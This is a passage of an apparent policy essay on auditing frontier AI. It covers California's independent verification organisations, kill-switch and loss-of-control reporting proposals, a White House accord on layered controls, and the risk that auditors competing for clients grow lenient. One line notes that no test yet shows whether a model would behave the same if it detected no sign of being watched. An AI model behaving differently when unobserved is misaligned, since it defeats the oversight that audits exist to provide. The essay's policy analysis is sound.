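Those documents would be valuable to an inspector. But the enforcement powers that Mondaq describes concern alleged violations. The state's Government Operations Agency can investigate these and, if it confirms one, can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Unlike PCAOB inspections, which don't depend on a complaint, this process requires somebody to suspect a violation first, and a poor audit can look good to anyone who sees only the report.

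SB 813 adds a voluntary class of state-designated auditors, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must show expertise in AI risks and how to measure them. Each IVO will report every year on matters including its standards and methods. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, also described working groups to help identify AI safety standards. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case, which gives developers some reason to pay for one.

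The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which the governor signed on 18 September, brought the deadlines forward. The Government Operations Agency must publish the criteria and application procedures for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and set up the auditor register by 1 December 2027. Mondaq sometimes gives the May date for the register, which contradicts the order. An IVO's first annual report is due no sooner than 12 months after its designation, so the first public summaries of IVOs' methods are unlikely before mid-2028. That is too late to help anyone planning an Illinois audit in January 2028.

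#### The November recommendations

The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

- placing IVOs inside large frontier developers
- requiring independent verification of developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models
- adding loss-of-control incidents to the list that developers must report

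On the second of these, the order suggested verification under standards an IVO had judged adequate. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, gives the state a larger role. It recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into test procedures and give their unredacted findings to state regulators, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reported.

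CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several more recommendations that would affect auditors. The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise, and would consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would have to report a critical incident within 48 hours, down from 15 days.

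The report also suggests funding a public computing service, CalCompute, through a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay to auditors. This seems a mistake if the surcharge rises with the fee, because a thorough audit would then carry a larger surcharge than a superficial one. A charge on AI companies' revenue could raise the same money without this problem.

None of the recommendations is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but he did not mention auditing in the statement that CalMatters quotes.

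### The White House accord and other proposals

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page voluntary agreement. National Law Review describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model will break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems.
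3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal and external reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

This arrangement is common in banks and other large companies, and it would be a clear improvement at a developer whose safety team reports only to the managers launching the product. But the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, does not require their reports to be published, and does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. The companies also agree to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law, so the companies could end up writing the first version of the rules that regulate them.

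Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state should license IVOs and make recommendations, and lawmakers could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A Massachusetts Senate bill would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic backs it, while OpenAI has backed a narrower version, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). At its current rate, the hypothetical developer would make about 80 releases between evaluations.

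Brundage, who runs AVERI, and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would write standards, subject to final government approval, and could discipline auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation. They also want the evaluation field to set up an accreditation programme with several grades and endorsements for specialties, so that a group could qualify to test biological capabilities without being an expert in server security. They propose legal protection for good-faith auditing and safety research, but only for auditors who follow established best practices.

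| Proposal | Who writes the standard | Who can penalise a bad auditor | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state sets requirements for auditors but has not chosen an audit standard | The state | Law, with deadlines in 2027 |
| California's November recommendations | The state sets baseline standards, and licensed IVOs turn them into tests | The state, by revoking licences | Needs legislation |
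| White House accord | The companies, in regular meetings | Nobody, apart from the client | Voluntary commitment |
| Virginia's HB 797 | Under study | A state agency, if lawmakers approve licensing | Bill possible in early 2027 |
| "Auditor of auditors" | A nonprofit, with final government approval | The nonprofit | Proposal |

The established standard-setters could also do some of this work. The Transparency Coalition reports that NIST is updating its AI Risk Management Framework, which state lawmakers are using as a baseline. The update will help more with criteria than with audit steps. ISO already has rules for certifiers of AI management systems. The AICPA and the IAASB have drafting and comment procedures that a new body would need years to build, but they would have to bring in many more people who know how to test a model.

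### Developers, government or both

The best argument for letting developers write the standard is that they know the subject. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, accepts that frontier companies have much of the relevant technical expertise. A civil servant who has never run a large training job could easily write a requirement that is impossible to meet or too easy to get round.

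The argument against letting developers set the standard is that they benefit from a weak one. The American accounting profession also knew its subject, but Congress ended its self-regulation of public company audits in 2002. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed AB 1405 and SB 813, so companies don't oppose every outside rule.

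McNerney has called on governments and AI companies to create standards committees. These would be a sensible source of technical advice, provided that the developers on a committee cannot block its decisions. Public approval of the final text, as with the PCAOB, lets outsiders object to a weak draft. The committee would also need strict disclosure rules, because people in this small field change jobs often. Tino Cuéllar helped write the Carnegie report and now speaks for Anthropic on California's recommendations. Another member of the report's writing group has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which was consulted on those recommendations.

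### Detailed rules or principles

A standard could set a detailed rule, such as nine runs of every dangerous-capability test, or a principle, such as enough runs to distinguish a real difference from noise. Auditors will find the rule easier to apply consistently, but nine runs won't suit every test.

In 2004 the PCAOB issued a detailed standard for auditing companies' internal controls. Companies complained about the cost, and many auditors spent time on minor controls because they thought the standard required it. In 2007 the PCAOB replaced it with a shorter standard, now called AS 2201, that directs auditors to the areas of greatest risk. It still has firm requirements but gives auditors more freedom in how they meet them.

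Frontier AI probably needs a similar mixture, with the parts updated on different timetables. The main standard could contain lasting requirements, such as testing the version that the company releases. It would change only after public comment. A separate manual could hold the detailed test procedures, each with a version number and an expiry date. A small technical committee could replace an outdated test within weeks. The expiry date matters because committees rarely delete old steps, and an auditor who skips one may have to explain why.

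### Adopting early or waiting

Governments deciding when to regulate face what Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting too soon may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Ziosi and colleagues propose using early laws to produce evidence, and they expect California to strengthen its rules later.

Waiting has already set auditing back. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required the largest developers to have outside safety audits. Those first audits would have been experimental too, but auditors would now have some results to learn from. Two years later, a report Newsom commissioned recommends mandatory independent verification.

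Waiting could also leave developers with several incompatible standards. Ya Libnan reports that states are considering more than 600 bills on AI. Most have nothing to do with audits, but a few differing audit laws would be enough to cause this problem. SB 813 partly addresses it by letting a company reuse work from a substantially similar audit. Acting early also carries a risk, because a poor standard can last a long time once auditors have trained staff and built software around it.

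A provisional standard for the simpler checks seems better than either extreme. Auditors already know how to confirm that a test finished before release or that the right person signed off, but not that a model would behave the same way if it detected no sign of being watched. A standard that prescribed a test for this would give readers false confidence. The provisional standard could expire after two years unless the body renewed it.

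### The case for licensed private verifiers

California's IVOs come from a broader idea about regulating AI. Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Fathom's proposal resembles one that Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic published in 2023. Hadfield was also one of the four experts who advised on California's November recommendations.

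Under Fathom's proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private verifiers to check whether developers achieve them. A developer that joins the scheme must get certified by a verifier and receives some protection from lawsuits in return. The verifiers compete, so each has a reason to invent faster and better tests. If a verifier fails to deliver the required outcomes, the government can take away its licence. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued that this would keep factual questions about a model separate from political choices about what to allow.

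This is an attractive division of labour, because elected officials are better placed to decide how much risk the public should bear than to design a test for deceptive behaviour. SB 813 includes only part of this arrangement. Designation is voluntary, and the effect on lawsuits is much weaker than guaranteed protection would be.

#### The comparison with credit-rating agencies

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that competition would push the verifiers to be more lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks packaged loans together and paid credit-rating agencies to grade the packages. If one agency refused to give the top grade, AAA, the bank could go to a more compliant one. These agencies had government recognition, as the verifiers would. But a strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings came about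 a decade later and were never large enough to threaten a firm's survival.

Customers may not correct this. A company buying an AI model may prefer a verifier that demands little, since most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Someone buying a building, by contrast, wants strict fire inspections because a fire could kill them. Scholl also doubts that facts can stay out of politics, and points out that vaccines are a political issue despite the evidence that they are safe.

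Assigning verifiers at random would prevent a developer from choosing a lenient one. Scholl replies that this would remove the competition that was supposed to produce better tests. He also notes that in Hadfield and Clark's version, unlike Fathom's, the private regulator could impose meaningful penalties without cutting off its own income.

People in the field already feel the incentive problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, according to CalMatters. Random assignment need not end all competition, because verifiers could still compete for an accuracy bonus like the one in the Gujarat pollution trial. California's suggestion that the state assign evaluations would make this possible, although the November recommendations leave it as something to consider.

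The threat of losing a licence over bad outcomes is a weaker answer, because catastrophes are rare. If a lax verifier allows a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the state would probably keep renewing the licence. It would have to judge verifiers by their work instead, reopening their files and repeating some of their tests, much as the PCAOB does with accounting firms.
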